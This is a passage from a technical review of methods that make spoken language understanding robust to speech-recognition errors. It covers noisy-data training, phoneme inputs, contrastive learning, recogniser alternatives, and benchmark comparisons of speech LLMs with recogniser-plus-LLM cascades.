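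All three kinds of noisy training lowered accuracy on clean text. The 18-point fall on the second task needs checking, because three separately trained models oddly got exactly the same score. The new method lost 2 to 4 points on the other two tasks. Its gain on transcripts also shrank from 6.9 points at the heaviest noise to 1.4 at the lightest. An accurate recogniser produces mostly near-clean text, so such training could lower accuracy overall.

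The drop in performance on unaltered text may come from leaving that text out of training. Jung and colleagues appear to have trained BERT only on altered text, but Cohn's team kept the accurate transcripts in training, and performance on them did not drop. Mayhew's mixed-case training also included the originals, and performance on normal text fell by less than a point.

The method also beat NoisyGen on spoken conversations with a travel agent, ranking the right entry in a list of frequently asked questions first 66.4% of the time, against 57.1%. This is a weaker test of transfer, because the researchers chose the error rate using a validation set transcribed by the same recogniser as the test set. Their program alters one word or part of a word at a time, so it seldom imitates errors that span several words.

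### Adding the sounds of words

"Boston" and "Austin" are spelled differently, but when spoken they differ by little more than an opening "b". A text model normally has no direct information about how words sound. *PhonemeBERT* (Sundararaman, Kumar and Vepa, 2021) supplies this information as phonemes, the individual sounds that make up words.

The method has four steps:

1. One recogniser writes the words, and a second writes the phonemes it detects in the audio.
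2. A program joins the two sequences into one input and marks each item as part of a word or part of a sound.
3. The model, which starts as RoBERTa, practises on about 160,000 transcripts. The program hides 15% of the items, and the model predicts them from the words, the sounds or both. If "boston" is hidden, its phonemes help to identify it.
4. The model then trains on labelled examples of the task.

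The practice transcripts came mostly from synthetic speech with added noise. The researchers discarded any with a WER below 5% or above 40%.

On a test that sorts questions into fifty types, PhonemeBERT scored 81.4%, compared with 77.8% for a RoBERTa model trained on the same transcripts without phonemes. Ordinary RoBERTa scored 91.8% on the correct text, so adding phonemes closed about a quarter of the gap. Phonemes helped most on bad transcripts, raising accuracy from 72.5% to 77.5% where the WER was 30% or more, but they brought no gain where it was 10–20%.

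Phonemes from the audio can add information that the transcript lost, but most of the improvement came without that information. Accuracy was already 80.8% when a program derived the phonemes from the transcript's words. Those phonemes contain no new information, so they must have helped by putting the sounds of the words into a form the model could use.

This version may not work as well on real speech. When Chang and Chen, whose own method is described next, tested it on recorded commands for a home assistant, it scored 83.8%, against 84.0% for RoBERTa. The full method did raise F1 for sentiment detection from 70.3 to 72.5 on real call-centre conversations with a WER of about 25%.

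### Pulling clean and noisy versions together

A language model represents each sentence as a list of numbers, and a recognition error can make that list very different from the correct sentence's. Chang and Chen (2022), in *Contrastive Learning for Improving ASR Robustness in Spoken Language Understanding*, use contrastive training to keep the two lists similar.

Each training batch contains pairs of a human transcript and a recogniser's transcript of the same recording. The model computes the similarity s between a sentence and every other sentence in the batch. The training loss for that sentence is

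loss = −log( e^(s(partner)/τ) ÷ sum of e^(s/τ) over all the other sentences )

A transcript's partner is the other transcript of the same recording, and the sum includes it. The constant τ, which the researchers set to 0.2, controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity.

Suppose the batch contains only "the train from boston", its partner "the train from austin", and an unrelated sentence, "play some music". If the first sentence has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner and 0.4 to the unrelated sentence, the loss is 0.13. If the similarity to the partner falls to 0.5, the loss rises to 0.47. Training lowers the loss by moving partners together and unrelated sentences apart. The model also continues to predict hidden words, to retain what it learned from ordinary text.

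The second stage trains the model on labelled transcripts and teaches it to represent sentences with the same label similarly. Some labels no longer fit the transcripts, as when a recogniser turns "on" into "off" in a command. To stop the model from fitting these wrong labels too confidently, the researchers also keep its predictions close to those it made in the previous round of training.

The full method raised accuracy on the home-assistant commands from 84.0% to 85.3% with Google's recogniser, and from 68.1% to 70.3% with wav2vec 2.0, which made far more errors. Accuracy also rose slightly on commands that Google had transcribed perfectly, from 95.7% to 96.1%. About a quarter of Google's transcripts were perfect, so the training data probably included many clean sentences.

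When it used the same second stage, a rival method that compares a noisy transcript only with itself matched the 85.3% that pairing clean and noisy text achieved on Google's transcripts. On the worse wav2vec transcripts it scored 67.9%, so the pairs seem to matter more when there are many errors. Pairs can also reduce the need for labelled recogniser output. After the first stage, a model that learned the task from human transcripts alone scored 84.8% on Google's output, half a point below one that learned from recogniser output. A model that learned from both scored 85.6%.

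### Large language models

Most of these trials used models with fewer than half a billion parameters. *Data Augmentation for Training Dialog Models Robust to Speech Recognition Errors* reports that adding errors to the training data helps most when the model is small or the data are scarce, which suggests that LLMs would benefit less.

Binici and colleagues nevertheless found gains in three LLMs of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which wrote medical notes from recogniser transcripts of 57 acted consultations. They trained the models with adapters on 1,000 clean artificial doctor–patient dialogues, either alone or with one to three noisy copies of each. The scores are F1 for the medical terms in the notes.

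| Model | No training | Clean only | One noisy copy | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 19.9 | 20.4 | 20.9 | 22.8 | 22.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.8 | 16.8 | 23.9 | 24.2 | 22.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 21.3 | 21.2 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 21.0 |

The reported gain of up to 16% compares the best noisy version with no training. Part of it may come from having more training data rather than from exposure to recognition errors. The noisy copies increased the training data two to four times, and without a test that added the same number of clean dialogues, the two effects are hard to separate. Llama also scored higher on faulty transcripts after noisy training (22.8) than on human transcripts without training (22.1), so it had probably learned something about writing medical notes. The prompts and error rates came from the same consultations as the test, so transfer to other recognisers is untested.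 The researchers also did not test the trained models on clean transcripts.

On the transcripts with the most errors, the LLM's imitation errors affected Llama about as much as real recognition errors did. Without further training, Llama's F1 was 17.0 on real recogniser output and 17.4 on the imitation. With random insertions, deletions and substitutions it was 11.2, so random errors would overstate the harm that a recogniser does.

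Where labelled transcripts are unavailable, repairing transcription errors may be the only practical alternative. In *Extracting Biomedical Entities from Noisy Audio Transcripts*, Ebadi, Morgan and colleagues (2024) considered labelling noisy transcripts too slow, so they used GPT-4 to repair them. Assistants read patients' posts about drug side effects aloud, and the researchers added other voices and household noise to the recordings. Models trained on the written posts had an average entity F1 of 0.63 on the originals, 0.24 on Whisper's transcripts and 0.38 after repair with worked examples. On lists of animals and fruit read aloud, repair recovered only 0.05 of a 0.40 loss, because a list gives few clues to a missing word. In the *MEDSAGE* trial, repair by the much smaller Llama-3-8B made the notes worse for all three untrained models, so the method seems to depend on a strong model.

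In the 2026 trial by Hu and colleagues, adapters did not improve Llama-3.1-8B overall on conversational questions. Hu and colleagues also tested a method related to contrastive training, adding a penalty that pulled the model's internal representation of an altered question towards that of the original. The penalty made no difference to accuracy on the conversational questions. Only the models in the medical trial gained, possibly because the recognisers in that trial got 25–45% of words wrong, whereas the conversational questions contained no recognition errors.

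## Trials of keeping alternatives or using the audio directly

Training a text model on faulty transcripts cannot recover a name that the recogniser got wrong. The correct name may still be among the alternatives the recogniser discarded, or in the recording itself. Some systems therefore pass on several possible transcripts, and others give the language model the audio directly.

### Ranked lists, lattices and confidence scores

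A ranked list contains the recogniser's most probable complete transcripts, and some of the correctors described earlier used such lists. A word lattice stores the alternatives as a network in which transcripts share the words they have in common. A confidence score is the recogniser's estimate of the probability that a word is right.

Suppose a recogniser is unsure about three words in the train announcement. A small lattice would look like this:

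start → the → train → from *or* to → Boston *or* Austin → is → leaving *or* leading → end

Every route from start to end is a possible transcript. The nine words give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 transcripts, which would take 48 words to list separately. A lattice like this, in which any choice can follow any other, is called a word confusion network. In a general lattice, some combinations are not possible, so "from" might lead only to "Boston".

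The alternatives are useful when the next program has information that the recogniser lacks. Suppose the recogniser gives "Austin" a probability of 0.55 and "Boston" 0.45, but the caller's past bookings make Boston four times as likely as Austin. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11 for Austin and 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36 for Boston, so Boston is about 77% likely. A single transcript would have contained only "Austin", and a confidence score of 0.55 would have shown that the city was doubtful but not that the alternative was Boston.

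### Marking doubt in broadcast news

Even without alternative words, confidence scores can help a program find names. Palmer and Ostendorf (2001), in *Improving Information Extraction by Modeling Errors in Speech Recognizer Output*, built a lattice with two choices at each position. One was the recognised word, weighted by its confidence score, and the other was a token meaning "error", which took the remaining probability. To score a sequence of entity labels S, the program added up every pattern k of right and wrong words:

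score(S) = Σₖ P(k) × P(S | words, k)

If the recogniser wrote "president lasso" with little confidence in "lasso", most of the weight would go to the possibility that some unknown word followed "president". The word after "president" is often a name, so the program could mark a person there even though "lasso" doesn't look like a name.

The researchers trained the program on 98 news broadcasts and tested it on eight others, with a WER of about 30%. Using the recogniser's own confidence scores raised entity F1 from 68.4 to 71.4. Improving those scores and treating words outside the recogniser's vocabulary as a separate kind of error raised it to 73.4. The scoring also checked the words inside each entity, so no labelling could have scored above 86.4, and the method achieved 28% of the possible gain. Some of that gain may have come from training, since the program learned from transcripts with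 the real errors marked and the baseline apparently did not.

The method found the boundaries of more names, but many of those names contained wrong words.

Later systems used real alternatives. Horlock (*Named Entity Extraction for Speech*, 2003) searched lattices directly for names, which improved entity recognition but raised the WER, much as the task-specific language model did for travel requests. *Improving Spoken Language Understanding By Exploiting ASR N-best Hypotheses* (2020) reports relative gains of 14% to 25% in classifying the subject and intent of requests when the classifier used several transcripts of each request. The gains were larger where the recogniser's top transcript was wrong.

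### Alternatives in a language model's prompt

An LLM can take alternatives as ordinary text. In *Towards ASR Robust Spoken Language Understanding Through In-Context Learning*, Everson, Gu and colleagues (2024) wrote confusion networks into the prompt with a bar between the options, as in "how many total yards did denver game|gain?", and left out options with a probability below 0.3. Given one worked example, the models answered 4,800 spoken questions about written passages. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers.

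| Form of the question | GPT-3.5 | BLOOMZ-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct text | 47.9% | 36.7% |
| Most accurate transcript in the ranked list | 45.1% | 29.7% |
| Recogniser's first choice | 43.0% | 27.1% |
| Confusion network | 44.7% | 24.3% |

The network helped GPT-3.5 a little when the prompt included the worked example, but without the example GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with the network than with the first choice. The much smaller BLOOMZ did worse with the network. Both models are old, and a current LLM would probably handle the notation better.

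Extra options can also lead a model to a wrong answer when the recogniser's first choice is correct. The first choice for "what do these teachers not do?" was correct, but the network also included "knocked", "knock" and "due" as alternatives to "not do", and GPT-3.5 answered "knock". On questions with a WER above about 70%, the first choice alone worked better because so many of the options were wrong.

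The list limits what any model can gain from it. The first choices in this test had a WER of 19.4%, and picking the most accurate transcript in each list would have lowered the WER only to 12.8%, leaving about two thirds of the word errors.

The more recent *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (Bao, 2026) found almost no benefit from keeping several transcripts. It used 1,000 questions that require facts from several documents, such as which of two films had the older director. A synthetic voice with a Nigerian accent read the questions aloud, and Whisper large-v3 transcribed each recording five times, with increasing randomness. GPT-4o-mini then answered using all the documents retrieved with the five transcripts. With the simplest search method, F1 was 0.468 on the correct text, 0.331 with one transcript and 0.328 with five. Across four search methods, using five transcripts recovered at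 most 2.5% of the loss caused by transcription errors.

Bao concludes that the five transcripts repeated the same wrong names. For example, the film title "Hanuman Patal Vijay" became "Honourable Peter Vijay". The extra transcripts also retrieved extra documents, which may have distracted GPT-4o-mini and cancelled some of the benefit. Replacing each name with the closest-sounding name in the document collection worked slightly better, recovering 4% to 11% of the loss.

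#### Asking the speaker

If none of the alternatives is right, a voice assistant can still ask the speaker, but it first has to notice the error, and confidence scores are a weak guide. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proactive for Uncertainty* that a word the recogniser left out has no score, and that recognisers often give wrong words high scores. On clear recordings of financial calls, confidence scores flagged only 24% of the wrong words, while small detectors that use the recogniser's internal signals flagged 58% with the same false-alarm rate of 4%.

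The detectors also estimate the cause of each error. GPT-5.2 can then ask the speaker to repeat a word that noise has masked, or to spell one that the recogniser does not know. On distorted recordings of two sets of requests, up to three rounds of questions raised the quality score of the assistant's answers from 75.3 to 82.7 on one set and from 69.1 to 82.5 on the other. With the correct text, the scores were 86.7 and 84.5.

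These gains are probably larger than real users would see. GPT-5.2 also simulated the user, and a synthesiser spoke the replies in one clear voice. In a test on Indian-accented speech, the reduction in WER was about a third smaller when the replies had the original speaker's accent. The method also needs a live speaker, so it cannot help a program that processes finished calls.

### How audio enters a language model

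A speech LLM does not commit to a transcript before it starts the task. The common design, which *SpeechLLMs for Large-scale Contextualized Zero-shot Slot Filling* (2025) also uses, has three parts:

1. A speech encoder turns the recording into a long series of vectors, each a list of numbers that represents a fraction of a second.
2. An adapter shortens the series and converts the vectors into the form that the LLM uses for words. The adapter in that study shortens it eightfold, so 50 vectors per second would become about six.
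3. The LLM processes the converted vectors together with the written instructions and writes its answer.

Developers can train the adapter alone and leave the encoder and language model unchanged. Most of the speech LLMs that Liu, Hou and colleagues (2025) list in *VOCALBENCH-DF* take their encoder from Whisper. A speech LLM and a cascade can therefore share both an encoder and a language model, but in the cascade, Whisper's decoder chooses the words before the LLM receives any input.

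In principle, a speech LLM can use the context of the whole task to choose between "Boston" and "Austin", and can also use tone of voice and other acoustic information that a transcript omits. However, *SpeechMapper* (2026) suggests that the vectors converted from audio can disrupt an LLM more than an imperfect transcript does, because the LLM did not encounter such vectors in its original training. In its tests of spoken question answering, cascades scored close to models given the correct text.

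### Speech language models that behave like cascades

A fair comparison between a speech LLM and a cascade needs the same language model in both, or a difference in reasoning can be mistaken for a difference in speech recognition. Billa therefore compared three speech LLMs with cascades that combined Whisper large-v3 with the same or nearly the same language model. Ultravox, for example, is built on Llama-3.1-8B, so its cascade used that model too.

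Billa measured how often the two systems gave the same answer, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

κ corrects agreement for chance, so two systems that agree on 95% of items, where chance would give 25%, have a κ of 0.93. Ultravox and its cascade had a κ of 0.93 on sorting news stories by topic, 0.78 on common-sense questions and 0.75 on the sentiment of film reviews. On the common-sense questions, κ was only 0.65 when the cascade used a different language model, so comparing Ultravox with that cascade would have exaggerated the effect of using audio.

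When both systems got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, against 33% by chance. In 81% of these cases the transcript was correct, so the error came from the language model. Other shared errors came from mishearing the same word. In a question about a subway, both systems turned "mountie" into "Amante", lost the clue to Canada, and answered New York instead of Toronto.

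Qwen2-Audio agreed less closely with its cascade, with a κ of 0.54 on sentiment and 0.85 on news topics. Models therefore differ in how closely they behave like a cascade.

To test whether the models need an internal version of the text, Billa erased the parts of their internal signals that predict words. Accuracy fell to almost zero on every task, while erasing random parts of the same size lowered Ultravox's accuracy on news topics by only 4 points. But a model without access to the speech could still guess one news topic in four correctly. Accuracy near zero therefore suggests that the erasure also stopped the models from writing valid answers, which makes this result weaker evidence of hidden transcription than the shared mistakes.

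Speech LLMs did not consistently beat a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B at recognising emotion and sarcasm, where tone of voice should give them their clearest advantage. On emotions in dialogue from the television series *Friends*, the cascade scored 51.8%, the three open speech LLMs scored 30.2% to 43.6%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, scored 51.9%. On sarcasm, Gemini scored 68.1% and the cascade 60.0%, while one open model beat the cascade by a point. The two models that Billa examined internally still contained information about pitch and loudness but made little use of it.

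### Opposite results in noise

Billa added babble, a mixture of other people's voices, to the synthetic recordings for the topic, sentiment and common-sense tasks. At 0 dB, where the babble is as loud as the speaker, the cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.5 to 4.2 points. The speech LLMs lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on sentiment and common-sense questions. On sentiment, Gemini fell by 10.2 points, from 90.4% to 80.2%, while the cascade fell by 2.6 points.

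Billa attributes the cascade's advantage over the speech LLMs in the noise test to Whisper's training on 680,000 hours of varied audio. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen2-Audio's encoder also comes from Whisper large-v3. Whisper's decoder, which is trained to predict the next word, may account for some of the difference. The language models may also contribute, since the cascade used a different one from any of the speech LLMs.

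Jung and Choi found the opposite with spoken Korean questions about written passages. They compared Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a speech LLM, with a cascade of Whisper large-v3 and Qwen2.5-7B, the model that Qwen2.5-Omni's language component derives from.

| Recording | Cascade (F1) | Speech LLM (F1) | Speech LLM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.813 | 0.850 | 0.037 |
| +5 dB | 0.795 | 0.840 | 0.045 |
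| 0 dB | 0.761 | 0.814 | 0.053 |
| −5 dB | 0.666 | 0.735 | 0.069 |
| −10 dB | 0.518 | 0.630 | 0.112 |

Recognition errors don't explain all of this lead. The cascade's language model scored 0.819 on the original written questions, so even with a perfect recogniser it would have been 0.031 behind the speech LLM on clean audio. Qwen2.5-Omni's further training may have made it better at answering Korean questions in general, but it was not tested on the written questions, so the size of any such gain is unknown.

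The speech LLM still coped better with noise. From clean audio to −10 dB, its score fell by 0.220 (26%), while the cascade's fell by 0.295 (36%). About two thirds of the speech LLM's final lead therefore appeared as the noise increased. The lead had grown by only 0.016 at 0 dB, and most of the growth came below that level, in louder noise than Billa tested.

#### Testing the explanations with spoken commands

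Both studies used Whisper large-v3, so the recogniser cannot explain the conflict. Language and type of noise might, since Jung and Choi used Korean speech and mostly non-speech noise. Choi and Jung's later study with colleagues, *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), makes those explanations less likely, because Qwen2.5-Omni was usually still ahead on English commands with babble.

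The systems had to turn each command into structured data, such as an action and the device it applies to. The researchers trained both language models on the same written commands and tested both on correct text, a control the Korean study lacked. The table shows results for the 7B models, in per cent or F1 × 100.

| Task | System | Correct text | Clean recording | 5 dB | 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
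| Simple home commands, all details right | Speech LLM | 100.0 | 99.3 | 87.8 | 65.8 |
| | Cascade | 100.0 | 98.3 | 82.9 | 60.2 |
| Intent of varied requests | Speech LLM | 91.6 | 86.0 | 59.5 | 33.3 |
| | Cascade | 91.2 | 82.0 | 50.7 | 26.1 |
| Entities in the same requests | Speech LLM | 83.2 | 65.1 | 42.3 | 22.4 |
| | Cascade | 83.9 | 59.8 | 39.6 | 20.7 |
| Commands for a home product, all details right | Speech LLM | 94.4 | 90.2 | 76.8 | 55.3 |
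| | Cascade | 93.9 | 89.7 | 73.6 | 44.8 |

The cascade and the speech LLM scored within a point of each other on correct text, so a better language model does not explain the speech LLM's lead on recordings. In one example, Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the cascade interpreted this as a command to deactivate the feet. The speech LLM correctly interpreted the recording as a request for less heat.

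The advantage was less reliable for exact values. With the smaller 3B models, the cascade did slightly better on entities at 5 dB and 0 dB. In one request for "some rap music", Whisper transcribed every word correctly, but the speech LLM recorded the genre as rock. A transcript specifies the exact word, whereas a speech LLM can correctly identify a request for music and still get the genre wrong.

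Differences in task probably explain some of the conflict with Billa's results. Billa's topic, sentiment and common-sense questions have only two to five possible answers, and news stories contain several cues to their topic. Short commands give Whisper's decoder less context. At 0 dB, the cascade's accuracy on intents fell by 56 points, while Billa's cascade lost at most 4.2 points on any task at the same signal-to-noise ratio.

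The choice of speech LLM is at least as likely an explanation. Both results in favour of speech LLMs come from the Qwen2.5-Omni family, which Billa did not test. Running Qwen2.5-Omni on Billa's tasks would distinguish between the two explanations.

#### Newer voice agents

More recent tests cover complete voice agents but do not hold the language model constant across them. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) simulated calls to twelve agents about flights, staff services and computer support. An agent completed a task only if it left the company's records exactly as they should be, so one wrong character in a booking code could mean failure. Accents and background noise lowered scores by an average of up to 0.314 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the effect differed between types of agent, systems and measures. A result for one speech LLM, such as Qwen2.5-Omni, may therefore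 not hold for others.

Cascades also did well in two other comparisons. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), the best agent, a cascade, completed 71.0% of simulated phone tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Native Audio completed 64.0%. The standard errors were up to 5.5 points, so the ranking is uncertain. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) measures how well models issue instructions to other software. Cascades beat speech LLMs, especially at filling in details such as names and dates, which is consistent with speech LLMs' trouble with exact values. But one of the cascades used Qwen3-8B, while Kimi-Audio, the best speech LLM in the test, is built on the older Qwen2.5-7B, so the newer language model may explain part of that cascade's advantage.

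### Disfluent speech

A speech LLM receives every hesitation in the recording, whereas Whisper removes most fillers before the transcript reaches a text model. Liu and colleagues tested 22 speech LLMs on 2,300 synthetic spoken questions, altering each question in nine ways. Six of the alterations imitated disfluent speakers, and three added noise, music or other voices. The table shows selected results as the share of normal accuracy each system kept, so 1.00 means no loss.

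| System | Normal accuracy | Repetition | Fillers | Correction | Restart | White noise | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper with GPT-4o | 60.7% | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o-audio | 61.7% | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| Kimi-Audio | 45.5% | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Average of 22 speech LLMs | – | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

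The cascade kept 95% of its accuracy and the speech LLMs kept 82% on average, but this average combines very different models. Kimi-Audio kept more of its accuracy than the cascade did, though it answered far fewer questions correctly to begin with.

In the restart recordings, the speaker talked about something irrelevant for roughly half a minute to a minute, then said "Let's start over" and asked the question. Fourteen models kept less than 30% of their accuracy on these recordings, and the other eight kept at least 87%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the weaker models fail to discard the false start. The software may instead have cut off long recordings, since Whisper's encoder processes only 30 seconds at a time. One of the weaker models, VocalNet-qwen25-7B, kept 97% of its accuracy when the question came before the irrelevant talk and 22% when it came after, which is what a cut-off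 would produce.

GPT-4o-audio and the cascade with GPT-4o are the most closely matched systems, with similar accuracy on normal speech. GPT-4o-audio has a lower average because of white noise. Across the other eight conditions, it kept 97% of its accuracy, while the cascade kept 96%.

GPT-4o-audio's largest advantage came when the speaker repeated sounds within words, as in "ca-ca-capital". It kept 84% of its accuracy, while the cascade kept about 71%. Such repetition can make a recogniser write the wrong word, which the text model then has to interpret without the audio. Repeating whole words did little harm to either system. All the repetitions were synthetic, so the test does not measure how well either system would work for people who stammer.
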